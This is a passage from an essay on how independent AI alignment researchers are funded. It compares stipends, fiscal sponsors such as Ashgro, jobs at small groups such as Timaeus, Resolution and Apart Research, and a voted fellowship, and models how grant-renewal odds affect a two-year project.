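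Even a random sample of five would be too small. If 45 percent of all recipients had left, a random five would still include none of them about one time in twenty. There is also no comparison group. Payor might have carried on without Lightspeed, perhaps on SFF money from the start. Comparing everyone who just made it into the round with people who just missed it would be more informative, and Lightcone presumably has the records to do this.

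### No second round

Lightspeed appears never to have held another round under that name. Soon after the launch, a prediction market put the chance of a second round by the end of 2024 at 30 percent.

When Hepburn asked why Lightspeed Grants hadn't come back, Habryka said one of the big bottlenecks was funding. He meant money to run the programme, since he thought donors would supply the grants. Lightspeed had paid five evaluators $20,000 each and used about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it Habryka's own. He thought continuing would take about $500,000 a year, which is roughly 5 percent of the total recommended in the 2023 round and similar to the percentage Manifund charges large donors.

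Habryka had asked Open Philanthropy to pay for development and operations. By his account, it told him after about six months, without asking how much he needed, that it would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) broadly supports his account. It lists $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. This wording leaves slightly more room for new projects than Habryka remembered, but the exit grant is a clear sign that Open Philanthropy wanted to stop funding Lightcone's other work.

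Habryka said the decision wasn't crazy, because Tallinn was better placed to pay for a programme that mostly gave away Tallinn's money. But Lightspeed was supposed to bring in other donors, and Habryka thought Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged this work for years. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, replied that the field had lost valuable time this way and accepted much of the responsibility.

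FTX was also suing Lightcone after the exchange collapsed, and Habryka said this didn't combine well with giving away millions of dollars.

The people who won grants in 2023 therefore could not renew them through Lightspeed. A researcher with two years of funding could ignore Lightspeed's opinion of the results, but would eventually have to persuade another funder, as Payor did. Lightcone Commons has brought back the short application form and again lets individuals apply. Its 2 percent fee for evaluators would have come to about $192,000 on Lightspeed's grants, nearly twice what the five evaluators were paid in 2023. The larger fee may help recruit evaluators, but it does not cover the cost of staff.

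## What does a fiscal sponsor do for a single researcher?

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that handles a researcher's grant. It doesn't supply the money, so the researcher still has to persuade a funder, and the sponsor's fee comes out of the grant. SFF requires a sponsor, and Lightspeed could provide one.

Researchers use fiscal sponsors because some donors won't pay a person directly. Ashgro, an American charity that sponsors AI safety projects, says in its *FAQs* that private foundations and donor-advised funds are the most likely to insist on paying a public charity. A researcher could start a charity instead, but it would need a board, its own tax returns and its own insurance. Isthmus' *An alternative to the nonprofit model* (2026) describes a Wisconsin healthcare worker who wanted to set up a state registry of Parkinson's disease. She chose a sponsor because founding a charity was too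 much for what she called a "one-woman show".

### Who owns the money?

Suppose a donor gives $200,000 for one mathematician's research. Under full sponsorship, which lawyers call Model A, the donor pays the sponsor and the research legally becomes one of the sponsor's projects. The sponsor owns the money, signs the contracts and usually hires the mathematician. Ashgro generally works this way.

The looser form, Model C, keeps the project separate from the charity. The donor still pays the charity, but the charity makes a grant to the mathematician, who works independently or through a company. The International Documentary Association's *General Information FAQ* calls this a "pre-approved grant relationship", and it is common in film and the arts.

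| | Full sponsorship (Model A) | Looser form (Model C) |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs contracts | The sponsor | The researcher |
| How the researcher gets paid | Usually a salary | Grant payments |
| Who handles income tax | The sponsor withholds it from pay | The researcher sets money aside |
| Health insurance and pension | The sponsor may offer them, at the project's expense | The researcher buys them |
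| Work visa | The sponsor may be able to apply for one | The researcher needs another route |
| Who owns the research | Often the sponsor, unless a contract says otherwise | Usually the researcher |

The last row could easily surprise a researcher. Superbloom (2026), another American sponsor, tells projects that it will own whatever they create unless both agree otherwise in writing. A theorist who has persuaded SFF to waive its open-publication rule for a risky result should therefore put the same exception in the sponsorship agreement.

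A researcher employed by a charity still pays tax on their salary. In the United States, the sponsor pays half of an employee's payroll tax, while a self-employed researcher pays all of it. But the sponsor takes its half out of the researcher's grant, so the main gain is less paperwork. The timing of income tax can matter more. A self-employed American who receives two years' funding in one payment may owe tax on all of it that year, partly at a higher rate, while an employee is taxed on each year's salary separately.

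For a researcher from abroad, help with a visa may be the best reason to have a sponsor. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also sponsors outside projects, had made 32 successful British and American visa applications by the end of 2025, according to its *Special Projects*. It can also hire people in many other countries through an employer of record, a company that acts as the legal employer. A stipend from LTFF or Manifund comes with neither visa help nor employment.

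### Which comes first, the sponsor or the grant?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a sponsor because it can recommend money only to charities and, in a few countries, companies. Researchers need to have the sponsor in place when they apply.

Sponsors prefer researchers who already have funding or are likely to get it. Convergence Analysis, an AI safety research charity that hosts a few outside teams, asks for "strong funding prospects" and asks who is funding the work (*Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*). Ashgro gives a technical researcher who has already received a grant as an example of a strong candidate. This can make it hard for newcomers to find a sponsor, even when they need one to get their first grant.

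The easiest approach is probably to get a first grant from a funder that pays individuals, such as a Manifund regrantor, and use it to approach a sponsor. Convergence Analysis promises an answer within two weeks of an introductory call, so someone aiming for SFF's deadline of 22 April should arrange the call by the end of March. Convergence Analysis takes few projects and often has no room, so a refusal may have nothing to do with the research.

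A researcher could also set up a company and apply to SFF through it. SFF accepts existing companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia that have a bank account. But its background checks on companies can take one to three months, and the researcher would then have to keep company accounts. For one person doing mathematics, this seems like a lot of work to avoid a 5 or 10 percent fee.

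Sponsorship also means that the grant passes through another organisation before it reaches the researcher. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) estimates that charities receive their money about 20 business days after approval, but checks by a donor-advised fund can add one to three months. The sponsor may therefore wait about four months for the money, and then has to set up payroll if the researcher is new. A researcher with two months of savings could run out of money before being paid.

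### What the fee buys

Ashgro typically charges 5 to 10 percent of a project's income, depending on the project's size and complexity, or $10,000 to $20,000 on a $200,000 grant. At LTFF's median rate, the full grant could fund nearly 42 months of research, and the fee would use up two to four of them.

The table compares Ashgro with three other sponsors that publish a fee. One of them is Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE), a large Californian sponsor. Its terms come from an older listing in the Fiscal Sponsor Directory, *Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs*.

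| Sponsor | Fee | Cost on $200,000 | Projects it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% | $10,000–$20,000 | AI safety, including researchers working alone |
| SEE | 6.5% | $13,000 | Mostly social and environmental, about 250 in all |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | About $13,000 | AI safety and other extreme risks, spending at least $100,000 a year |
| Rethink Priorities | Usually from 14% | From $28,000 | New and growing initiatives |

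Convergence Analysis's spending minimum rules out many lone researchers. Someone living on LTFF's median rate spends about $58,000 a year, so a $200,000 grant would last them about three and a half years. To qualify, they would have to spend it within two years. A mathematician who wanted to live cheaply and think for longer would be better off with Ashgro.

Rethink Priorities does much more for its higher fee. Its five staff run hiring rounds, plan events, train managers and help write grant applications. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research organisation Epoch, credits the team with saving his staff hundreds of hours. But a researcher working alone has no hiring rounds to run, and might need only help with payroll and a visa.

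It also seems to work mainly with larger groups. By the end of 2025, it had supported 15 projects with total direct costs of $19.7 million, an average of about $1.3 million each. It had received 195 expressions of interest, about 13 per supported project, but this isn't quite an acceptance rate because some of those people presumably changed their minds or found another sponsor.

SparkWell is a poor fit for a different reason. The *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, describes it as a temporary home where projects can test ideas before becoming independent entities, which doesn't suit a theorist who never wants to run an organisation.

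Players Philanthropy Fund takes a wider range of projects. When Rethink Charity, a separate organisation from Rethink Priorities, closed its own sponsorship programme in 2022, it called the fund well established and cost-competitive. Researchers can also ask the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and research bodies such as Lightcone and Epistea. A research body may also provide colleagues and a desk, which could be worth more than a few percentage points off the fee.

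A sponsor may not be worth having for a small grant. Manifund already does much of what a Model C sponsor would. A researcher with $25,000 from one regrantor would pay Ashgro $1,250 to $2,500 and gain little unless they needed a sponsor for a salary, a visa or an SFF application.

### What a sponsor can stop a researcher from doing

Once the research belongs to a charity, it has to follow charity law. Ashgro can't support candidates for office, and it limits how much its projects can do to influence legislation. These rules will rarely affect someone studying neural networks, but they could matter to a researcher who also wants to campaign for an AI bill.

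Sponsors set their own policies in addition to what the law requires. In a guide for small charities, Northeastern University School of Law (2025) warns that some sponsors restrict how projects use their funds and oversee them closely, while others leave them mostly alone. The researcher should find out who approves purchases and how long approval takes, because a three-week delay in renting computing power can hold up an experiment.

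Slow payment can also be a sign that a sponsor is insolvent. Nonprofit Quarterly's *A Global Nonprofit Ponzi Scheme* describes a small biological station that was waiting a month for its money in 2011. Its sponsor, the International Humanities Center in California, said transfers stopped when the only employee who could process them went on holiday. The station's head offered to submit her requests earlier, got no reply to two emails, and then learned that the center was insolvent.

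### When the sponsor runs out of money

The Federation of Neighborhood Centers (FNC), a century-old charity in Philadelphia, charged its projects 10 percent, the top of Ashgro's usual range. It took on more groups than it could manage and began borrowing their money to pay its own expenses. Some projects' staff were not paid on schedule between 2023 and 2025. FNC announced in late 2025 that it would end its sponsorship programme, and 18 groups have since sued it, according to Philadelphia Magazine's *Why Are So Many Philadelphia Nonprofits Falling Apart?* (2026).

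The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that FNC's new chief executive blamed a "lapse of management" and denied embezzlement. An unpaid researcher would be in much the same position whether the cause was mismanagement or embezzlement.

WHYY's *'We have to save ourselves'* reports that a financial review found 24 groups had lost $426,081, while a campaign by affected groups put the losses at $719,812 across 62 groups. The review's figure averages about $17,800 a group, or nearly four months of living costs at LTFF's median rate. A researcher with a $200,000 grant in the account could lose far more.

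In 2023, one FNC client, the artist Zarinah Lomax, noticed that her statements showed more money than she thought she had. When she asked whether this was a mistake, FNC told her everything was fine. Her experience is a reason for some caution about online balances. Ashgro's portal lets researchers check how much funding they have left, but no sponsor's portal can prove that the cash is in the bank, so a researcher should also ask whether the sponsor keeps project money apart from its own and how many months of expenses it holds in reserve.

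Under full sponsorship, a sponsor's failure does more damage because the sponsor is also the researcher's employer. In Oakland, an arts project accused its sponsor of misappropriating the project's budget. KQED reported that the project's staff had gone without pay since August and without health insurance since September. A researcher on a work visa could also have to leave the country. In the United States, holders of the common H-1B visa usually have up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new employer, change their status or leave.

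A fiscal sponsor's closure can disrupt a researcher's work even when it is orderly. When Open Collective Foundation closed its programme in 2024, projects could accept donations until 15 March and have employees until 30 June, according to a letter from its programme officer, Strode. They had until 30 September to spend their money or move it elsewhere. A researcher on the foundation's payroll would therefore have needed a new employer three months before the deadline for moving the grant.

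Researchers can also change sponsors without a crisis. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, announced that it had left its first sponsor, Blue Marble Space, for SEE. In June 2025 the Ford Foundation approved a $750,000 grant through SEE for another project, to run until April 2027. That is a mildly good sign for SEE's other projects, since a large foundation trusted it with nearly two years of funding. But foundations don't always spot trouble early, and FNC's problems went on for about two years before funders commissioned an investigation.

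We can't judge from these failures how likely any one sponsor is to fail. Isthmus puts the number of fiscal sponsors at about 1,500, and the ones that pay everybody on time don't make the news. For most researchers, the risk that their sponsor fails in a given year is probably small compared with the risk that no funder renews their grant.

The two risks could occur together, though. Ashgro's income comes mainly from the 7.5 percent it takes of AI safety grants, so it needs $2 million in grants to cover $150,000 of its own costs. If AI company valuations crashed and donors such as Jaan Tallinn gave less, that income would fall just as Ashgro's researchers were looking for new grants. A sponsor with projects in several fields would be less exposed, even if it knew less about alignment.

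Having the funder pay in two yearly instalments would limit how much a researcher could lose if the sponsor failed. But the funder might change its mind before paying the second, so I would accept instalments only with a written commitment to pay it.

### More time, but not more freedom

A fiscal sponsor's fee slightly shortens the time a researcher can live on a given grant, but sponsorship can let them apply for larger grants that support them for much longer. After a 10 percent fee, a $200,000 grant leaves $180,000, or $7,500 a month for two years. Few researchers could raise that much by combining typical Manifund grants.

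A sponsor can also hold several grants and pay one steady salary from them. Suppose a researcher needs $6,000 a month and receives $36,000 in January and $72,000 in May. After a 10 percent fee, the two grants would cover just over 16 months without a break. The sponsor mainly saves the researcher some tax trouble and accounting, since an ordinary bank account could spread out the money in much the same way. The sponsor also has to follow the conditions on each grant, so the researcher can't simply spend computing money on rent.

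The salary usually lasts only as long as the researcher's grants, and a sponsor rarely has spare money to keep paying someone whose renewal is late. In this respect, the salary is not much more secure than a stipend, though it may feel that way.

Fiscal sponsorship has almost no effect on legibility pressure. A sponsor must check that the work serves a charitable purpose and that the spending is proper, and an obscure proof can meet both requirements as easily as a popular experiment. SFF doesn't ask for reports after it recommends a grant, though the organisation that sends the money may. The researcher can therefore spend two years on a problem without showing the sponsor a publishable result.

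The pressure returns when the researcher needs another grant, since the sponsor has no say in whether a funder renews it. Entry requirements may also add a little pressure at the start. A sponsor that wants strong funding prospects will more readily accept someone whose work funders already recognise, and a sponsor that charges a percentage fee has more reason to take on a growing team than one person with modest costs.

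## Does a job at a small research organisation give more time and freedom?

Unlike a fiscal sponsor, a small research organisation raises the money itself. Its leaders write the applications, and the researcher gets a salary, colleagues and a manager, but usually gives up some freedom to choose a topic. How long the salary lasts depends on the organisation's own grants, and some small groups have funding that lasts barely longer than a stipend.

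### Pooled grants and reserves

Suppose five researchers each live on a six-month grant with an 80 percent chance of renewal. They could stay independent, or form an organisation that pools the grants and pays everyone equally. If the organisation runs short of money, it picks at random who has to leave.

| Arrangement | Chance that a given researcher loses the next six months' pay |
|---|---|
| Each works alone | 20% |
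| Pooled, no reserve | 20% |
| Pooled, with one spare grant in reserve | 7% |
| Same reserve, but funders renew all five grants or none | 16% |

The organisation's reserve helps because it covers the first lost grant, whichever member loses it. Each member has to save only a fifth of a grant to build that reserve, while someone working alone would have to save a whole grant to be covered for six months. Without the reserve, pooling grants wouldn't help on average, because the organisation would lose as many as its members would have lost separately.

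Real organisations probably fall somewhere between the last two rows. A handful of funders pay for most alignment research, and they tend to run short of money at the same time, as they did in 2023. Having three donors gives an organisation much less protection if they all cut back in the same year than if their finances are unrelated.

An organisation can also protect work that looks unimpressive from outside. A manager who has watched a researcher discard four bad definitions can explain to a funder why the fifth is promising, or base the application on a colleague's results. The man who quit alignment in 2020 thought he lacked people to vouch for him, and managers normally do that for their staff.

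Colleagues can also catch mistakes early. Resolution, a new alignment organisation, argues that separate groups might exchange ideas only every six months. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, they would have very few exchanges before then.

### Timaeus, from six months to a merger

Timaeus went through several of these arrangements in three years. It began as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structures inside a neural network form during training. Four Manifund regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, and it announced itself as an organisation in October. It was remote-first at the time, and its members worked together mainly through online seminars and a chat server.

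That autumn the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $426,000, and Lightspeed added $29,400. Ashgro received both. Manifund's regrantors and SFF provided more money in 2024.

By 2025 Timaeus had its own charity, Timaeus Research Inc., and SFF recommended a grant directly to it. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving made Timaeus two much larger grants that year, of $2 million and $1.5 million. Timaeus advertised full-time research jobs from April 2025 at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. Even the lowest salary was about a fifth higher than a year's funding at LTFF's median rate.

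Those jobs came with a set subject, which was applying singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning depends on the geometry of a model's possible solutions, to alignment. In early 2026 Timaeus was also recruiting researchers on contracts at $50 to $100 an hour. Even with $3.5 million in recent grants, it was offering these researchers terms not obviously more secure than a stipend.

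In June 2026 the founders joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to start a new non-profit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). It soon changed its name to Resolution. Its launch post lists seven founders, four of them from Timaeus, including Jesse Hoogland and the head of research, Daniel Murfet. A recruiting notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* says that Resolution "merged with Timaeus" and was approaching 30 staff.

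Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms the sum and the conditions on about a third of it, and names Coefficient Giving as the only funder for now. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation, less time than applicants wait on average for an answer from LTFF.

Secure funding came late for someone who joined Timaeus in 2023. The grants in the first two years were much smaller and came from funders that decide afresh each year, so a researcher could not have known in early 2024 whether there would be a salary in 2026.

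### Other groups in the same round

Manifund tells the story of Timaeus and its 53-fold valuation because it ended well. Timaeus also had unusual advantages, including a head of research who had given up a tenured mathematics post. A fairer test would follow every small group that raised money at the same time. SFF's lists allow a rough version of that test for four groups that work at least partly on theory.

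| Group | Late 2023, including Lightspeed | 2025 | Part of the 2025 sum that needed matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $455,400 | $276,000 | $206,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) | $243,500 | $706,000 | $306,000 |
| Principles of Intelligence (PIBBSS) | $186,000 | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
| Orthogonal | $713,000 | Not listed | None |

Orthogonal got more than Timaeus in the same round, through the same sponsor, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't list it among its 2025 recommendations. This doesn't show that Orthogonal failed, since it might have closed, found other money, not applied or failed to persuade anyone. But a donor choosing between the two in late 2023 had no simple way to tell which would end up inside a $160 million organisation.

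The amounts also changed a lot for groups that returned to SFF. Without matching donations, Timaeus could count on only $70,000 from SFF in 2025, less than a sixth of what it had received in 2023. It did fine because Coefficient Giving had taken an interest in it. The three evaluators on the Freedom Track accounted for nearly all of the amount recommended for ACS, a research group sponsored by the Czech charity Epistea. A different panel might easily have recommended much less, and the salaries of everyone in the group depend partly on that money.

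### Who has to show results now?

When a researcher takes a job, whoever runs the organisation takes on the pressure to impress funders, and sometimes doesn't pass it on to the researcher. The best example is a team of five theorists who joined Resolution in 2026: Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They work on agent foundations, the attempt to build a mathematical theory of minds and how they reason.

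Resolution's new Agent Foundations team plans to continue its own agenda. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that slowing the race towards it is generally a higher priority. He also says that joining Resolution doesn't mean endorsing everything else it does. An independent researcher would take a risk by saying any of this in a grant application.

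Eisenstat could presumably have stayed independent for some time. SFF's 2025 recommendation for his research programme would support one person for more than three years, even at Wentworth's old LTFF rate. Gillen says one reason for the team's move is to find out whether AI can speed up their research, and he also mentions the attraction of working with other people who love theory.

Resolution's structure should help protect this kind of work. A handful of research directors have substantial autonomy over direction, culture and hiring, and report to Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. In its recruiting notice, Resolution asks how to sustain a culture of celebrating negative results. This is encouraging, but sustaining that culture when a large grant comes up for renewal is harder than asking about it.

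Resolution wants to raise larger sums once it can demonstrate success with partly automated research, and part of its present grant depends on how fast it hires. Its leaders are therefore under pressure to grow and to make automation work. A theorist who gets little from AI tools might eventually feel some of that pressure, even if nobody asks them to publish papers.

Researchers at Apart Research face the pressure much more directly. Apart runs weekend research events and trains people to publish on AI safety. In its 2025 fundraising appeal on Manifund, it told donors that $100,000 would enable four peer-reviewed papers, and promised 10 to 15 papers over the year. Publishing steadily is a sensible goal for a training programme, but a fellow who spent the whole year finding out that a question was badly posed would have produced nothing that counts towards these targets.

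Apart also learned from the campaign that its applications had included too few anecdotes. In a forum discussion, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, it said it had been surprised by how much anecdotes mattered to funders, and it then collected personal stories from participants. A good operations team can do this work without disturbing anyone's research, but a group of three people has no operations team, so the researchers have to do it themselves.

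### When the organisation runs short

Apart made that appeal because its money was due to run out in June 2025. It wanted $954,800 to pay eight staff and run its programmes for twelve months. It set out what smaller amounts would do:

| Amount raised | Result |
|---|---|
| $120,000 | Apart survives, but cuts staff and all programmes |
| $238,700 | Three months of research and events |
| $477,400 | Work continues to the end of 2025 |
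| $954,800 | Work continues into 2026 |

A donor who had given about $300 asked on the forum why Apart, which had eight employees, had no cash reserve. Apart answered that it had been confident LTFF would renew its funding because it had outperformed its last grant. LTFF turned it down. By Apart's account, the person who evaluated its application rated it second highest, but LTFF was short of money and couldn't afford a grant that size. Other funders had answered late, and Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped.

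Apart could not easily have avoided this by saving. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous twelve months, enough for eight and a half months of its proposed budget. Saving a tenth of that income would have covered less than one extra month. To build a substantial reserve, Apart would have had to hire fewer people from the start, and funders might then have seen less activity to reward.

Apart Research's list of what it could have done better starts with staying better informed about shortfalls at the foundations it relied on. This would have given its staff more warning, but it would not have brought in more money. Manifund's regrantors gave it $115,000, enough for about six weeks of its full budget. The organisation survived and later described itself as operating at capacity and unable to support all its qualified applicants.

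An employee at Apart that spring had a manager and only a few weeks of guaranteed income, less than someone halfway through a six-month stipend has.

In a 2025 pitch to donors, the AI Safety Research Fund said that Aether, a small group that studies the safety of AI agents, had $200,000 to cover salaries and expenses until 1 December, about six months away, and nothing after that. One of the three researchers listed in the pitch, Rohan Subramani, was about to start a PhD in Toronto and planned to continue his Aether work as part of it. The PhD probably let him plan further ahead than a job at Aether alone could.

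In April 2026, Lyptus Research, the Sydney group that Manifund's regrantors funded, needed bridge funding, which keeps a group going until a larger funder decides. A bridge grant can keep a short gap from breaking up a team that a funder was about to support, but the staff still have to wait for that decision.

Some organisations don't survive the gap. Arkose, a small non-profit that helped experienced machine learning researchers move into AI safety, closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. It did no alignment research of its own, but it depended on much the same funders as groups that do. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held individual calls with 311 professionals, and 78 percent of them said the first call had sped up their involvement. (Only about half gave feedback straight after the call, and they may have been the more satisfied half.)

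In the year before it decided to close, Arkose applied to every major funder of this kind of work and to several minor ones. It got little feedback, and often none. With little runway left, its staff chose to close rather than change the work drastically to appeal to funders. I find this one of the more telling cases because a lone researcher whose topic has gone out of favour faces the same choice. An employer can only shield people from the pressure to make their work legible to funders while somebody is willing to fund the employer.

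Bigger groups are more financially secure, and empirical ones seem to find money more easily. FAR AI, which tests and studies existing AI systems, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from backers including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). This was more than forty times what Apart had raised in the year before its appeal. FAR AI could probably lose one of those funders without closing. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving alone, as Stan reported, so its staff have plenty of time for now but much less protection if that funder withdraws.

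### What the jobs ask for

Employers and hosts differ a lot in how long they offer to pay and what they want back.

| Host | Terms | Who chooses the topic | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, 2025 jobs | Full-time salary | Timaeus, within singular learning theory | Applications to alignment |
| Resolution's agent foundations team | Job; the announcement gives no length | The team | New theory about minds |
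| Apart's Lab Fellowship | Three to six months | Usually develops from an idea at an earlier event | Publication-quality research |

An independent theorist would want Resolution's terms, but few can get them. All five members of the team were experienced, and the organisation let them bring an agenda that already had a name and a literature. Resolution as a whole doesn't currently plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and admits that this could reduce opportunities for them. Gillen says his team will later hire interns and junior researchers, but they would presumably work on the team's questions, at least at first.

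Apart is open to people with far less experience, and its programme is part-time, so fellows can keep another job. That makes it a fairly safe way to try research, but it doesn't pay for a year of thinking. Fellows are likely to leave with a paper, which may help when they apply elsewhere.

Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, has offered a year-long residency that falls between a stipend and a job. Residents are experienced people who receive a salary and work alongside the other researchers in the building, but mostly choose their own projects.

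The residency still ends after twelve months. If a resident started in January and the next funder took as long as LTFF does on average, they would have to apply by 7 November to hear back before the residency ended. By then they would have a little over ten months of work to show, compared with four for someone on a six-month stipend. That is enough time to recover from one bad idea, but probably not two. A permanent contract would be better only if the employer could keep paying it, since a year of committed money is worth more than an open-ended job at a group with three months of funding left.

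This is also why nobody should expect these jobs to make researchers as bold as the tenured professors in the grant survey, whose salaries don't depend on whether one foundation renews a grant. Before accepting an offer, a researcher should ask how many months of salaries the organisation has in the bank, which funders supplied the money, and when those funders will next decide on renewal.

### Why stay independent?

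The best argument for independence is that an organisation only pursues ideas that somebody in charge thinks are worth paying for, so nobody hires for an unusual idea that only one researcher believes in. Resolution makes nearly the same argument about the AI companies. It says their safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, and that researchers who join with other plans find it hard to resist more urgent work. It acknowledges that it faces the same risk.

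One grantmaker gives an example of what an independent researcher can produce with little money. In the discussion under a proposal called *Alignment Fellowship*, the grantmaker recalled paying a mathematics PhD about $12,000 to spend probably a year learning the field. The recipient found "glitch tokens", fragments of text that make language models behave strangely, and the result was for a while among the most popular research on the Alignment Forum. A small organisation seems unlikely to hire somebody to look for that. The same $12,000 would have paid a Timaeus researcher on the lowest salary for about two months.

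A grantmaker naturally remembers the grant that led to a finding, and the discussion doesn't include the number of similar grants that led to nothing. The recipient also needed someone who would look for promising strangers. But with grants that small, a funder could afford many failures.

The argument against working independently is that it is getting harder for some kinds of research. Resolution expects the most advanced AI models to stay unavailable to the public long after they are developed. Companies might share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security, which a single researcher can't do. If AI tools speed up mathematics as much as Resolution hopes, even theorists could fall behind without access. Large groups can also pay for the engineers and computing that automated research requires.

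This is a strong reply for anyone whose work depends on the newest models, but a weaker one for a theorist who mainly needs quiet. It also assumes that the organisation would hire the researcher. Five respected theorists could negotiate to join Resolution and keep their agenda. Somebody with an equally unusual agenda and no reputation would probably have to give it up to get a job, so a stipend may be their only way to work on it.

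Resolution has set aside a small regranting budget for research outside the organisation. If some of that goes to individuals, it could partly make up for the experienced people Resolution hires away from the rest of the field. Resolution has not said how much it will give or to whom.

### A fellowship chosen by vote

The *Alignment Fellowship* proposal aims to give people the security of a salary without an employer. A prospective donor was considering paying about three people for two years each to work on whatever they saw fit, with no conditions. The fellowships would go to people who wanted to work on existential risk but had to spend much of their time earning money in other ways. The proposal objects that grant applications make people worry constantly about how others will judge their work, which distorts the work.

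Because the donor didn't want to choose the fellows or rely on grantmakers, every member of the Alignment Forum would get one vote, which they could delegate. Anyone could nominate anyone, including themselves, and the top three would win.

Commenters liked the money but mostly disliked the vote. Several pointed out that researchers would spend time promoting themselves instead of writing applications. People might also start posting on the forum mainly to win votes. One commenter thought the vote might work once, but expected people to game it if it continued. Voters would also need to be good at predicting who will do good research, which is a different skill from doing research.

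This objection seems right to me. A researcher applying for a grant has to persuade two or three evaluators, who can at least ask questions and read a technical appendix. To win an election, the same researcher would have to be known and liked by hundreds of people, most of whom will never read the work. An obscure theorist would be worse off under elections, even though the winners would have two years free of any pressure.

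The commenters suggested several ways to choose better:

- About ten nominators, unknown to one another, could each put forward a few people, and the donor would pick from those.
- Respected researchers could rate one another's judgement. The ratings of people whom others trust would count for more, so one well-known admirer could lift a newcomer.
- A prediction market could guess which proposals a busy expert would like most, and the expert could veto the results.

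Secret nominators look like the simplest improvement, since nobody can lobby someone they can't identify. The donor liked the secrecy but doubted they could base the final choice on anything better than a "vibe-check". The prediction market would be harder to game than a vote, but another commenter warned that it would mostly fund imitations of whichever expert it was built around. A network of ratings might help newcomers more than the other two, as long as busy people filled in the forms.

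The donor also asked how much to pay, mentioning the $200,000 that the Thiel Fellowship gave its fellows. Three grants of that size would cost $600,000. One commenter suggested $75,000 a year, at which the same money would support four people for two years. The commenter also saw a strong case for a bare safety net of $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years, which would support at least eight people. Few people who have a family or live in an expensive city could accept that little, so the cheapest option would favour young and frugal applicants.

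Whichever version a donor chose, the fellows would eventually have to plan what to do next. If the fellowship ran only once, they would be applying elsewhere by the middle of the second year. If it could be renewed by vote, they would have good reason to spend part of that year trying to win support from the voters.

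## How would the same two-year project fare under each arrangement?

A string of stipends, a large S-process grant and a job could all pay for the same piece of research. The comparison here follows one researcher with a theoretical question, and rests on these assumptions:

- The question takes 24 months of full-time work.
- Living costs, including tax and insurance, come to $8,000 a month, or $192,000 in total.
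- The researcher has already won a first grant.
- Each renewal has a 70 percent chance of success, whatever happened before.
- A rejection ends the project.

None of these figures comes from a funder's records. The $8,000 falls between LTFF's median rate of about $4,800 a month and the $15,000 it paid John Wentworth.

### What renewals do to a long project

With six-month grants, the researcher needs three renewals to reach month 24. If each renewal has a 70 percent chance, the chance of getting all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. Everyone gets the first six months, 70 percent get the next six, 49 percent get six more and 34 percent get the last six. The average funded time is therefore 6 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343), or 15.2 months.

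With twelve-month grants, the project needs only one renewal. Its chance of being funded through month 24 is 70 percent, and the average funded time is 12 × (1 + 0.7), or 20.4 months.

| Chance at each renewal | Six-month grants: reach month 24 | Six-month grants: average months | Twelve-month grants: reach month 24 | Twelve-month grants: average months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1% | 7.8 | 24% | 14.8 |
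| 50% | 13% | 11.3 | 50% | 18.0 |
| 70% | 34% | 15.2 | 70% | 20.4 |
| 90% | 73% | 20.6 | 90% | 22.8 |

The top two rows use real acceptance rates. Excluding applications it rejected without a full evaluation, LTFF accepted 50 percent in the period Bergal and colleagues covered and 23.7 percent in the eleven months Zhang and colleagues covered. Renewal applicants presumably did better than these overall rates, but someone who won a first grant in early 2023 could have faced both rates within a year.

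Six-month renewals would need to succeed about 89 percent of the time to match twelve-month renewals that succeed 70 percent of the time. The true gap could be larger than the table suggests, because researchers on longer grants have more to show when they reapply, which should help. But it could also be smaller, because the funder of a twelve-month grant risks $96,000 each time instead of $48,000 and may be more selective.

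A theoretical project is probably hardest to renew at the start. If the three renewal chances are 50, 70 and 90 percent, the researcher still has a 32 percent chance of reaching month 24, but the average funded time drops to 13 months because more people lose their funding at the first renewal.

The researcher can also improve the odds of renewal. Suppose they spend two months of each of the first three grants on smaller results that funders can judge easily, and this raises every renewal chance from 70 to 90 percent. Their chance of being paid for all 24 months is now 73 percent. The average time spent on the original question stays at 15.2 months, because the longer funding makes up for the diverted time. But even with all four grants, they spend only 18 months on a question that needs 24, so they never finish it. Anyone with rent to pay would be sensible to make this trade, so legibility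 pressure can stop a long project even when no funder asks for quick results.

A funder with $1.92 million could give ten researchers two years each, and all ten would have time to finish. With six-month grants and 70 percent renewals, the same money would start about sixteen researchers, of whom about five would reach month 24. This is a good trade if the funder drops the weakest projects. If it can't tell after four months which definitions will work out, it is dropping people more or less at random and gets about half as many finished projects.

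### Are three funders really three chances?

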